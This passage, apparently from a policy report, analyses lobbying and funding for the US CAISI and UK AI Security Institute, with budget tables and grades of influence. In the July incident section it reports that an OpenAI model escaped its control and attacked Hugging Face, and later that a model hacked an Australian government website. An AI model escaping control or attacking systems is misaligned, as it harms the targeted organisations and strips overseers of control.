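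Companies may have stopped signing for political reasons. Those that signed in 2024 were supporting the sitting administration's request, but signing in 2025 meant asking for money that the new administration had not requested. However, the companies did not resume signing after the White House proposed a large increase for CAISI in April 2026. Some, particularly those with CAISI testing agreements, may have preferred to speak to officials directly, so a missing signature doesn't show that a company opposed the money.

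The coalition also changed its argument. In 2025 it said the money would help prevent AI misuse that could threaten public safety and national security. In their later letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its partners still mentioned protecting the public, but they put more weight on American competitiveness and told the committees that NIST's work would serve the President's AI Action Plan. The change made sense because Republicans controlled both the White House and Congress.

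The coalition did not offer its own figure in any of the three letters. The first two repeated NIST's figure of $47.7 million, and the third gave no figure. If Congress had granted the $47.7 million, it would have been impossible to tell from the amount whether the committees were listening to the coalition or to NIST. An independent estimate of what testing costs would have made the coalition's influence easier to trace and, according to the information account of lobbying, been more useful to legislators.

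### A ceiling for CAISI and a floor for NIST

The FY2026 wording, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, sets a minimum for NIST's AI work ("no less than" $55 million) but only a maximum for CAISI ("up to" $10 million), so NIST could follow the instruction without giving CAISI any money. If CAISI's money counts towards the $55 million, at least $45 million has to go to other AI work at NIST.

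Appropriators may have set the floor to stop NIST from moving AI money to its other laboratories, and the ceiling to stop CAISI, a new and fashionable centre, from absorbing the older AI programmes. Soft earmarks seem to have steered some research money towards rare diseases, but this one capped CAISI's funding without guaranteeing it any. NIST's managers could still give CAISI less than the cap.

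Advocates have blurred the distinction between minimum and maximum funding. MacKenzie wrote in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, the advocacy group's announcement of the House vote, that the bill allotted "up to" $55 million for NIST's AI work, when $55 million was the minimum. The group's April 2026 letter described the $10 million for CAISI as allocated, when it was the maximum.

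Congress's $10 million limit may also not cover CAISI's whole budget. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives CAISI's existing base as $11 million. Perhaps the limit covers only the money for expanding CAISI's work, and NIST adds a little from elsewhere. The $10 million that FedScoop reported CAISI received in each of the three years matches the limit, but may not be exactly what the centre had available.

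Congress also required agencies to submit their spending plans within 45 days of the FY2026 law, so NIST's was due by 9 March. It was still under review in mid-June, more than three months late.

NIST also committed only $38.2 million of the $51.0 million it had for AI in FY2025, about three-quarters. The rest didn't expire, and NIST planned to commit $70.0 million in FY2026, well above that year's $56.0 million appropriation. The uncommitted money suggests that a larger FY2025 appropriation might not have paid for much more testing that year. It doesn't show that CAISI had more money than it needed, because the figures cover all of NIST's AI work and the agency lost many staff in 2025.

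### What Congress and the White House each preferred

Quantum technology and biotechnology are useful comparisons for NIST's AI work because NIST groups all three as "critical and emerging" technologies, but the coalition's letters asked specifically for AI money. The amounts below are in millions of dollars, with the change from the previous column in brackets.

| NIST programme | FY2025 | FY2026, set by Congress | FY2027, White House request |
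|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 51.0 | 56.0 (+10%) | 73.0 (+30%) |
| Quantum | 62.0 | 90.0 (+45%) | 62.0 (−31%) |
| Biotechnology | 41.1 | 57.4 (+40%) | 38.0 (−34%) |

In FY2026, after two coalition letters, AI received a far smaller increase than quantum or biotechnology. NIST's AI work gained $5 million, about a tenth of what the coalition had asked for, and CAISI's limit did not rise. These results are poor evidence that the letters had influence. The letters might still have helped a little, because quantum and biotechnology have their own lobbies and AI might have received even less without one. The comparison is also rough because NIST introduced these budget categories only in its FY2027 request and calculated the earlier figures itself.

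CAISI's supporters had reason to worry in February 2025, when press reports said that NIST was preparing to dismiss recently hired staff, including some at the institute. But the FY2026 request did not list a cut to AI, and NIST described AI as one of the priorities that savings elsewhere would let it fund. This weakens the argument that the coalition saved CAISI from a cut. CAISI's funding limit did stay level while NIST's laboratory funding as a whole fell by 1.6 percent, but a proportional cut to CAISI would have been only about $160,000.

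For FY2027, the White House requested a programme increase for only one part of NIST, CAISI. The additional $16.053 million would bring the centre's budget to $27 million. About $11 million would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and published evaluations of leading models. NIST justified the increase by citing the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan and fast-growing demands on CAISI.

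The White House published that request before the April 2026 letter, so the letter cannot have caused it. The earlier letters could have influenced the request, but they went to Congress, and no public record connects them to the confidential talks between NIST, the Commerce Department and OMB. Companies that met officials during those talks had a better opportunity to influence the request than the coalition did, but there is no record of what they asked for.

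### What an increase would buy

The request includes 34 new posts, mostly for researchers, engineers and computer specialists. NIST expects hiring to take time, so it budgeted for the equivalent of only 25 full-time staff in FY2027. Their salaries come to $3.7 million, less than a quarter of the increase. The rest would cover benefits, research contracts, equipment, communications and other costs. The research and evaluation scientists would earn about $144,000 or $169,000 a year, depending on grade. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House Science Committee in July that candidates for such jobs could easily earn more in the private sector.

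NIST said that it would publish eight reports on tests of leading models in FY2027 with the funding increase, and four without it. By June, publication looked doubtful. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Kratsios and the national cyber director about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings, and asked them to let the centre publish where possible. An executive order that month had put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of a classified process to test models' cyber abilities.

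So the administration could want CAISI to have more money while giving it less independence. A larger budget would be only a partial success for the coalition if the test results stayed secret. An assessor should record what a group wanted the money used for, as well as how much it requested.

### The FY2027 bills and the December deadline

The House Appropriations Committee (2026) had printed a draft of its report by 5 May, two weeks after the coalition's letter. It proposed $725.4 million for NIST's laboratory programmes, according to Gates and Szakal. That is $3.8 million less than the White House requested and $118.5 million less than in FY2026. With that total, NIST could give CAISI the full $27 million only by cutting other laboratory work, much as the White House had proposed. In the same account, the bill also included $274.6 million of earmarks for outside projects.

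The Senate committee proposed more money for NIST. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of its November bill, gives the agency $1.1 billion in total, while the White House requested $853.9 million. The summary lists AI among the fields the money should support but does not mention CAISI. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) labelled the bill text a draft to prepare for a committee vote. The text's first page still has a June date, a sign of how far the process had fallen behind schedule.

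The current stopgap expires on 11 December 2026. Extending it without an exception for CAISI would keep the centre's funding close to its FY2026 level. If the extension runs to 31 March, half the fiscal year will have passed before a full budget can take effect, and NIST will have less time to fill the 34 posts. If Congress passes nothing, funding will lapse and NIST will have to suspend much of its work.

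A newly elected Congress takes over in January, so the coalition may have to make its FY2027 case again while it prepares its FY2028 letter. A group that lobbies repeatedly can spend another year's effort getting back to the same point.

### The export-control bureau

The same advocacy group had better results at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which the same appropriations bill funds. Congress raised the bureau's budget by $44 million for FY2026, to $235 million. For FY2027 the White House requested another $215 million, which the U.S. Government budget document called the largest investment in the bureau's history. The Senate draft would give BIS $414.2 million, an increase of $179.2 million, or 83 percent of the increase the White House requested.

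Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) supported the request in a letter of 22 April, after the White House had announced it, and praised the administration's "consistent advocacy" for the bureau. In the FY2026 round, the group lobbied for both BIS and CAISI. The administration supported BIS, whose funding grew by 23 percent. NIST had not asked for an increase for CAISI, and the centre's funding limit did not change.

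This suggests that the White House's position mattered more than the group's letters, but two programmes are too few to be sure. BIS also had an urgent case that legislators could easily understand. The Justice Department had uncovered the smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of advanced AI chips into China, and members of both parties wanted tighter controls. This may have persuaded Congress and the White House separately. The group may also have influenced the administration before it published its request, in which case lobbying would partly explain the executive support.

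A programme can also survive without the White House's support. The Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, another NIST programme, funds a national network of centres that advise small manufacturers. The White House tried to abolish it in both the FY2026 and FY2027 budgets. Congress kept its $175 million for FY2026 and forbade NIST to reduce the number of active centres. The House committee included the same sum for FY2027.

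Unlike CAISI, the manufacturing programme has recipients and customers in many legislators' home areas. At least 85 percent of its money must go directly to the centres. A member of Congress who defends the programme can point to a local office and the firms it helps. Without such ties, outside pressure to fund CAISI probably needs support from the White House or a very determined appropriator.

### Two bills to put CAISI into law

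CAISI's supporters have also tried to establish it in law, because without a legal basis a commerce secretary can rename, reorganise or close the centre much more easily. Four senators, two from each party, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026, according to MeriTalk. The bill would make CAISI permanent, set up prize competitions and require agencies to release at least 20 datasets for AI research. The Senate Commerce Committee approved an earlier version in 2024, but it did not become law.

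Jay Obernolte's House bill, H.R. 9363, includes $20 million a year for CAISI, twice the centre's current limit but $7 million less than the White House requested for FY2027. At the Science Committee's meeting on 25 June 2026, Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million a year, which would have added $480 million over six years. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill, Roll Call reported. Obernolte withdrew the amendment, along with another that would have removed a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire.

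Obernolte explained the withdrawal by saying that nobody yet knew what the centre needed. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said that she would have voted for the larger sum, so the withdrawal doesn't show that opponents defeated it. A credible outside costing could have helped, since the sponsor wanted a higher figure but lacked the evidence to defend one.

### The July incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face. Both companies had signed the coalition's 2024 letter. The next day Kratsios appeared before the House Science Committee and agreed with Obernolte that CAISI would benefit from more resources. Obernolte said the incident "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission" and that the centre actually needed nearly $100 million a year.

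This support predated the attack. Obernolte had proposed the same $100 million nearly four weeks earlier. The White House had requested its increase in April, so Kratsios was agreeing with a position the administration already held, and he didn't endorse Obernolte's figure. The attack gave both men a vivid argument and may have won over other legislators.

The attack's effect on the budget is harder to judge. The Senate committee released its bill almost four months after the attack, so it had time to respond. The bill offered NIST more money than the White House requested, but the difference cannot be attributed to the attack, because $175 million of it could come from keeping the manufacturing programme. Both chambers were also already more generous to NIST than the White House was before the attack.

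Any funding increase that Congress eventually approves could plausibly be a response to events rather than to lobbying. AI models had become much better at cyberattacks by 2026, and officials could see this without lobbyists telling them. Both causes can also contribute, as when an incident makes legislators want to act quickly and they adopt a proposal that a lobby has repeated for years. Showing that this had happened would require evidence that legislators took a figure, a task or some wording from the lobby's earlier proposals.

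### Fellows paid by outside funders

Some critics argue that safety advocates gained influence less visibly, by paying for congressional staff. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that recruits and places people with technical knowledge. Some fellows had worked for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.

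The critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards speculative long-term dangers and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to leading AI companies that might benefit from rules that smaller rivals could not afford to meet. In their view, a legislator might mistake a fellow's advice for neutral staff work when it reflected the funder's priorities.

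Horizon replied that it did not pursue a particular policy agenda, and Open Philanthropy said it did not choose or place the fellows. Supporters also pointed out that Congress has few technical experts and has long used outside money to bring them in. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in congressional offices since 1973. In December 2023 Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI fellows through that association. Companies and safety advocates were using much the same method, so the conflict-of-interest objection applies to both.

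The replies answer only part of the criticism. A funder can shape advice without giving orders, because a programme attracts people who already share some of its concerns. But that doesn't make the advice wrong, and the legislator who employs a fellow can reject it. If Hall and Deardorff are right, a fellow would make the most difference to a legislator who already wanted to act on AI.

The dispute is weak evidence about CAISI's budget. The two committees where fellows worked later approved bills to make CAISI permanent, but they write authorisation bills, and the appropriations committees decide the money. A fellow might have helped with the Senate version in 2024, but the House committee approved its bill unanimously in 2026, almost three years after the dispute. No public record shows a fellow asking for CAISI funding on a funder's behalf, so the placements alone do not meet even the "contact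 shown" grade.

### Grading the case

The coalition's lobbying for FY2025 and FY2026 is graded "contact shown". It wrote to the right legislators before they decided and asked for a specific amount. Congress gave the research account no increase in the first year, and in the second it raised NIST's AI funding by only a small part of the amount requested. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon get the same grade for FY2025 as the safety groups that signed with them, and so does Anthropic for FY2026. The first $10 million, for FY2024, came too early for the coalition's letters to have influenced it.

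FY2027 is also graded "contact shown". Even if Congress gives CAISI the full $27 million, the coalition's April letter would not qualify as "request matched", because it asked for more money without naming a figure, so any increase would fit. The BIS campaign would qualify if the Senate's $414.2 million became law, because that sum would provide most of the $215 million increase the group had asked Congress to support. The higher grade would not necessarily mean that the group had more influence over BIS funding, because the White House had asked for the same increase first.

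A final FY2027 figure of about $10 million would mean that even the White House's support had not been enough. A figure of $27 million would suggest that Congress had followed the administration's request. A figure near $100 million would suggest that Obernolte's estimate had reached the appropriators, perhaps partly because of the July incident. To credit the coalition with any of these results, an assessor would need a draft, an email or a staff note showing that its arguments had changed the figure.

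## Access to ministers and the funding of the UK AI Security Institute

Ministers and officials set UK AISI's budget inside government, so anyone who wants to influence it needs access to them. Public records of this access are fairly good on names and dates but contain almost nothing about money.

### A taskforce that changed its purpose

UK AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The government announced an initial £100 million for it on 24 April 2023. The announcement focused on building British capability in the technology and getting businesses and public services to use it safely. Testing other developers' models for dangers was not yet the main purpose.

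On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and discussed the risks of AI with them. In a speech on 12 June, Sunak presented the same £100 million as funding for AI safety. He added that the three companies had agreed to give Britain early or priority access to their models.

The government had announced the £100 million a month before the May meeting, so the meeting cannot have produced the money, but it may have helped to change what it was for. Others were making the same case as the companies. Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, had argued in the Financial Times in April that governments should slow a race towards "God-like AI", and in June the government made him the taskforce's chair. Matt Clifford, another technology investor, was advising the government and helped to prepare that autumn's international safety summit at Bletchley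 Park. On 30 May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

All this happened within about two months, so the dates can't show whose argument persuaded Sunak. The three companies are graded "contact shown" for the taskforce's purpose, but the meeting doesn't justify any grade for the amount of funding.

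The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The government promised to continue the institute's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. That promise is a useful baseline for the later budget decisions.

### The £240 million

The government's June 2025 spending review gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The money was part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for expanding the use of AI and the British AI industry. In *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025), the law firm Osborne Clarke described the institute as one of the review's winners.

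The institute's annual funding is set to fall by 9 percent, before inflation. In April, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or DSIT (2025), allocated it £66 million for 2025–26. In October, DSIT (2025) published longer-term plans that set aside £60 million a year for the four years from 2026–27, or £240 million in total. DSIT described the money as enough "to maintain current operations".

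Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece from September 2026, presented the institute's £240 million total and "an annual budget of about £66 million" as if they were separate sums.

DSIT's October plans also allow a comparison with other programmes in the same department and spending review. The amounts are in millions of pounds.

| Programme | 2025–26 | 2029–30 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Research and Innovation | 8,811 | 9,986 | +13% |
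| National Measurement System | 130 | 145 | +12% |
| National academies | 217 | 235 | +8% |
| UK Space Agency | 668 | 720 | +8% |
| UK AISI | 66 | 60 | −9% |

If the institute's budget had kept pace with any of the other four programmes, it would have received between £276 million and £289 million over the four years. It received £36 million to £49 million less. Of the nine programmes in DSIT's plans, only the contribution to European Union programmes also falls by 2029–30, and the terms of British membership explain that fall. The comparison isn't exact, since the £66 million may have included one-off costs and DSIT calls its figures a guide. But it doesn't support the idea that somebody lobbied successfully for a bigger institute.

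Someone might still have protected the institute from a deeper cut. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 was not bound by the 2023 promise. It soon put a planned supercomputer in Edinburgh on hold, although the 2025 review revived the project with £750 million. But nobody can be credited with saving the institute without some sign that it faced similar treatment.

Even very good access to ministers did not secure growth for the institute. Clifford wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan for the government, and one of its 50 recommendations was to continue to support and grow the institute. Five months later ministers announced £2 billion to carry out the plan in full, but the institute's share was only enough to keep it at about its existing size. Around £1 billion was for computing capacity, and up to £500 million was for a new unit to support British AI companies.

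### A new name in the same week as a company agreement

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. DSIT's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also publicised a new agreement with Anthropic on using AI in the economy and public services. Kyle had met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 10 February and signed the agreement on the 13th. He also met Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the 10th.

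Given the timing, one might suspect that AI companies asked for the change. But Kyle's meeting record gives the purpose of the talk with Amodei as the coming agreement and "the UK's AI ecosystem", and does not mention the institute. A strong alternative explanation is that the British government wanted good relations with the Trump administration and may have preferred the word "security" for that reason, whatever the companies thought. The meetings took place during an international AI summit in Paris, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, said on 11 February that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

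It is also unclear how much changed. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", but DSIT ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech and announced a new team to study criminal misuse. Some developers might welcome less work on bias but not more work on dangerous abilities. The change does not meet the "contact shown" grade because there is no record that Anthropic or any other company discussed the institute's name or remit beforehand. There is also no sign of reward or punishment in the budget, since DSIT described the £66 million it allocated seven weeks later as continued investment.

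### How often ministers meet technology companies

Critics of the government usually measure access by counting meetings. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that technology firms and their lobbyists had attended at least 639 ministerial meetings, compared with 75 for child-safety groups. This is good evidence of unequal access, but ministers see technology firms about mobile coverage, satellites and investment as well as AI. A telecoms company discussing rural broadband is not competing with a children's charity for attention on the same decision. The number of meetings also doesn't show how long they lasted or what anyone asked for.

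*Revealed*, an investigation by the campaigning news site Democracy for Sale, counted 161 meetings in Labour's first six months in office. Ministers held 90 of them with five large American companies, and senior officials held another 47 with the same companies. The other 24 were ministers' meetings with two lobby groups, techUK and the Startup Coalition. Google had 46 of the meetings, more than any other company.

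Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister "too cosy" with Google and Amazon* (2025) found that Kyle held 15 meetings with seven American companies from January to March 2025, up from ten in the previous quarter. Google and Anthropic had four each, Amazon and OpenAI two each, and Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia one each. The official return supports these figures, but they seem to leave out a large round table in California on 20 March that executives from Google and Meta attended. They also count the signing of the Anthropic agreement as a meeting, although little persuasion is likely to happen at a signing.

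### What the official purposes reveal

The meeting returns can show how often ministers recorded discussing safety with AI developers. DSIT's ministers reported the following numbers of meetings in 2025 with at least one of four specialist developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Canadian company Cohere).

| Return | Entries naming the four developers | Purpose mentions AI safety or security |
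|---|---|---|
| January to March (DSIT (2025)) | 12 | 0 |
| April to June (DSIT (2025)) | 7 | 0 |
| July to September (DSIT (2025)) | 7 | 0 |
| October to December (DSIT (2026)) | 2 | 0 |

The 28 entries cover 27 meetings, because two ministers both listed a round table on AI and jobs. Three entries concerned copyright, four mentioned an agreement between a company and the government, and two mentioned regulation. The only purpose listed for Kyle's meeting with Anthropic on 30 July was "Meeting to discuss AI."

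Ministers recorded AI safety as a purpose of three meetings, all in the last quarter and none with a company. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, discussed it with the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, and with Stanford University. He also met Mila, a Canadian research institute, about the International AI Safety Report. Ministers recorded talks about AI and cybersecurity with Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products and does not compete with the four developers.

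Safety came up in at least one meeting between a developer and a minister, although the meeting was about something else. Notes that Democracy for Sale obtained under freedom of information law show that Hassabis met Kyle for 25 minutes in July 2024 and agreed to act as a "sense check" on the government's work on "AI opportunities, legislation and safety". This let Hassabis comment on policy before outsiders saw it, but the published account of the meeting contains no request about the institute's budget.

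Fuller records of ministers' meetings are hard to get. When somebody asked for the briefings and notes from five of Kyle's meetings in 2024, DSIT released only part of them, about two months later. In its *Response* (2025), DSIT gave several reasons for withholding the rest, including national security, commercial interests and the need for a "safe space" in which ministers and companies could discuss unfinished policy. The last reason has some merit, because a company is unlikely to explain a weakness in its model if the minutes will be public, but the same reason can be used to withhold a request for money.

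The returns are more useful for checking timing. Only one entry about the 2025 spending review dates from well before the review was published on 11 June. On 1 April a junior minister, Feryal Clark, met an external panel that included Lego and University College London, but no AI developer or AI safety group. All the other entries are from 10 and 11 June, when departments already had their settlements. For example, Kyle discussed the outcome with the Confederation of British Industry and five scientific bodies, and another minister did so with techUK.

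techUK (2025) had sent the Treasury a written submission in February, early enough to matter. A submission about the whole spending review counts as contact about the institute only if it asked for something for the institute. OpenAI met Kyle twice in April, while departments were still bargaining with the Treasury, but the stated subjects were possible collaboration, public services and data centres. On the ministerial returns, no AI developer reaches "contact shown" for the £240 million.

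### The adviser outside the returns

The Guardian reported that Varun Chandra, the business adviser to the then prime minister, Keir Starmer, held 16 undisclosed meetings with executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Apple and Meta between October 2024 and October 2025. The newspaper made four freedom of information requests over 12 months to get the details, because British political advisers don't have to publish such meetings.

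Chandra discussed regulation in at least four of the meetings, and executives from Meta, Microsoft and Oracle raised AI, data centres or the government's AI growth zones. He also agreed to help an Oracle executive meet Starmer. He may have had more than 16 meetings with technology companies, as the Cabinet Office refused to say whether he had met any others.

The reported subjects did not include the institute or its funding, so these meetings are not evidence that a company changed the institute's budget. They do weaken any argument based on gaps in the ministerial returns, because a company or a safety advocate could have discussed the institute with an adviser like Chandra without leaving a public trace.

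The institute has its own access to ministers, which counts of outside meetings do not include. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser in early 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute*. Hogarth, whom the UK government named as the institute's chair in March 2025, met Narayan that September to discuss "UK AI priorities". People who run a public body can ask for money as part of their job. If they succeed, an outside group that made the same request may take the credit.

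### The government's defence

DSIT told Tech.eu that it made "no apologies for regularly engaging with the sector", and that such contact had helped to attract £44 billion of investment in AI. City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close* reported that Kyle told a Google Cloud event that meeting technology companies was "how you deliver value for the public", and invited them to bring their best ideas and prices. The public sector spends about £21 billion a year on digital technology, so ministers who refused to speak to suppliers would buy badly. Downing Street told the Guardian that meeting businesses was a core part of Chandra's job.

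The argument for government contact with companies is particularly strong for AI testing. The institute depends on developers to let it examine unreleased models, so the government has to talk to them, probably quite often. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

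Ministers need to talk to companies, but that doesn't justify keeping the meetings secret or hearing so much less from others. Tim Flagg, who runs the British AI trade body UKAI, told City AM that smaller firms' voice "is not being heard". Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI, told Democracy for Sale that it was as if the only people with something to say were "the ones with something to sell". Ministers could address both complaints by meeting more people, without meeting Google less often.

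### From a meeting to a decision

People with money or useful connections may get more meetings because officials favour them, or because they have more to discuss. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman separated these explanations in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), a randomised experiment in the United States. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members who lived in the district and had donated to political campaigns. The organisation told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that these members were donors.

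Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew that the visitors were donors. The offices that knew were chosen at random, and the visitors described only as constituents were also donors, so a selection effect, such as donors being better informed or more persistent, cannot explain the difference.

The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed anything Congress did. The chance that a request changes a decision is

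$$P(\text{change}) = P(\text{meeting}) \times P(\text{change} \mid \text{meeting}),$$

if the request can work only through a meeting. Kalla and Broockman measured an increase in the first factor. Suppose that donating raises the chance of a meeting from 5 to 15 percent. If one meeting in 50 changes a decision, the chance of success rises from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. If meetings never change decisions, it stays at zero however many the donors get.

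The British evidence has the same gap. Developers met ministers often in 2025, and the institute's planned budget fell. More of the new AI money went to computing and company support, which were closer to the meeting subjects that companies and ministers recorded. That could be a sign of influence, but the government had already adopted the Action Plan in January, and supporting it was the stated reason for several meetings. British ministers also have reasons unrelated to donations for meeting AI companies, so the American ratio of three or four to one should not be applied to them.

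### The extra £120 million

The institute's largest known funding increase came in the first Budget of a new government. HM Treasury announced the additional £120 million on 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported the same sum from the Budget.

The Treasury did not say what period the £120 million would cover, but said a smaller increase for the AI Economics Institute would cover three years. If the £120 million covers the three financial years from 2027–28 to 2029–30, the AI Security Institute's budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. If it covers only one year, the budget will triple and then fall back. A month later, AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) put CAISI's funding at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's,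 a ratio that fits the £60 million budget from before the increase.

Before the Budget, the trade body techUK, which has more than 1,100 member companies, asked in *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) for multi-year funding for the institute and a commitment to keep its remit unchanged. Afterwards, techUK called the increase "a welcome win" in *Budget Bytes* (2026).

techUK's member companies may want the institute to be well funded because its tests can reassure their customers. They may also want its remit to stay the same because that makes the institute less likely to become a regulator. The government did not publicly promise to keep the remit unchanged. It is also unclear whether the new money is multi-year. Multi-year funding was the most specific part of techUK's request, since its summary did not name a sum.

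That summary contained about 20 requests, and a group that asks for that many things will usually get some of them. On AI, techUK also welcomed more money for a scheme that buys research from British companies. It did not get an investment credit for open-source AI, support for small businesses adopting AI, or a dedicated budget for the government's plan to develop independent checks on AI systems. The successful requests were for programmes the government already ran, while two of the three unsuccessful ones would have needed new tax breaks or business support.

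In the same Budget, the government announced funding for other AI security programmes: £165 million for protection against biological threats, £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in computer systems and £60 million for a national cyber defence project. Some of these may have had lobbies too. But ministers were putting more money into security in general, so the institute might well have gained funding without techUK's submission.

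Recent security incidents gave ministers reasons to increase the funding. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the increase to incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government website. AI models also found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, and governments and companies shut down websites on 22 October to protect themselves. The shutdowns came two days before the Treasury's announcement, probably too late to affect the amount, but the earlier incidents could have affected it.

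By September, Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, had also given Narayan a seat in the Cabinet, so the institute had an advocate where ministers settle priorities. Burnham later told MPs that he "had to be persuaded" to make the appointment and was extremely relieved that he had made it, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. This is an unusually direct admission that advice changed a decision, but the decision was about a ministerial post rather than funding. If Narayan then argued for the money, whoever persuaded Burnham might have done more for the institute's budget than techUK did.

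10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that Burnham also spoke to Amodei and Hassabis in late November and asked what they were seeing in their own research. The £120 million was already a month old by then, so those calls can only have influenced later decisions.

Safety campaigners had also been lobbying, though mostly not for the institute's funding. In December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians backed a call for stricter AI regulation organised by Control AI, a campaign group whose supporters include the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. The campaign may have made AI risk harder for ministers to ignore, but it was not a request to fund the institute, so it doesn't meet the standard for "contact shown" for the £120 million. The Center for AI Safety's meeting with Narayan a year before the Budget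 doesn't meet it either.

techUK does reach "contact shown", because it put the institute's funding to the Treasury before the announcement. A multi-year profile for the £120 million would strengthen its case for "request matched", though it would still have received only the money and not the promise about the remit. The security incidents and Narayan's promotion are strong enough rival explanations to rule out "change attributable" for now.

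## Safety funding negotiated as part of a package

Before the 2026 Budget, techUK asked the Treasury for multi-year funding for UK AISI and a promise to keep the institute's remit unchanged. Companies, legislators and governments often combine requests like this. A concession is bundled when one side will grant it only as part of a wider deal. Bundling makes influence harder to judge, because a programme can gain money in a package even if hardly anyone who voted for the package cared about the programme.

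### Why parties bundle

A vote shows whether a legislator supports an item but not how strongly. Bundling items lets legislators accept things they mildly dislike to get things they badly want. Suppose three legislators are deciding on funding for an AI testing centre and a subsidy for chip factories. The table shows the gain or loss to each legislator's state, in millions of dollars after tax.

| | Testing centre | Chip subsidy | Both |
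|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator A | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| Legislator B | −2 | +5 | +3 |
| Legislator C | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Total | +1 | +1 | +2 |

Each item fails by two votes to one if A, B and C vote on them separately, but the two pass together by two votes to one because A and B each accept a loss of $2 million to gain $5 million. C loses from both items, so C would support the package only if one item made the other more valuable or if A and B added something for C's state. A and B could afford to do that because the package gives the three states a combined gain of $2 million.

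If each loss is 4 instead of 2, A and B still come out ahead, by 1 each, so the package still passes. But C loses 8, and the three states together lose 6. If C's state has three million people and the other two have one million each, most of the people live in the state that loses.

This can happen in the US Senate, where every state has two votes whatever its population. Diana Evans's *Pork Barrel Politics* (2011) describes research showing that Senate leaders could build a majority cheaply by directing federal money to small states. The evidence that they do the same with individual local projects is mixed.

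Repeated trades can make everyone worse off, as William Riker and Steven Brams showed in the 1970s. Suppose A and B make the harmful trade above, then B and C make a similar one, and then A and C. Each legislator gains 1 from two of the trades and loses 8 from the third, for a net loss of 6. With the first set of numbers, each would have a net gain of 2. The passage of a package is therefore weak evidence that it was a good bargain.

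Bundling also helps when legislators don't trust each other. If legislator A votes for legislator B's subsidy in March in return for B's vote in June, B may break the promise. A single vote on both items removes that risk, but only if both take effect together. If A gets a change in the law immediately and B gets a promise of money in later budgets, B still has to trust future legislators.

### Local projects and general laws

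In 1985 the House committee that writes tax law was about to vote on a major reform that would close many loopholes. Its chairman, Dan Rostenkowski, phoned members that morning to tell them about tax breaks he had added for their districts, including some for stadiums and a convention centre. Members who planned to vote against the bill got nothing. Evans (2004) uses the episode in *Greasing the Wheels* to introduce the argument that leaders often win votes for laws of national importance with small local benefits.

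Evans tested this on highway bills, the North American Free Trade Agreement and Senate spending bills. Members would obviously vote for the final version of a bill that paid for a road in their district, but a bill usually faces other hurdles first. The chapter *Highway Demonstration Projects and Voting on the Federal Highway Program* therefore examines whether members who received projects supported the leaders' positions more generally.

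Meyers (2006) reports in a review, *The Return of Budget Deficits in the United States*, that in most cases leaders used projects to hold their coalitions together. But they also spent more over time. Loyal members could see waverers being rewarded, so they had a reason to threaten to defect too. The effect is harder to measure because leaders favoured members of their own committee and other leaders, some of whom might have supported them anyway.

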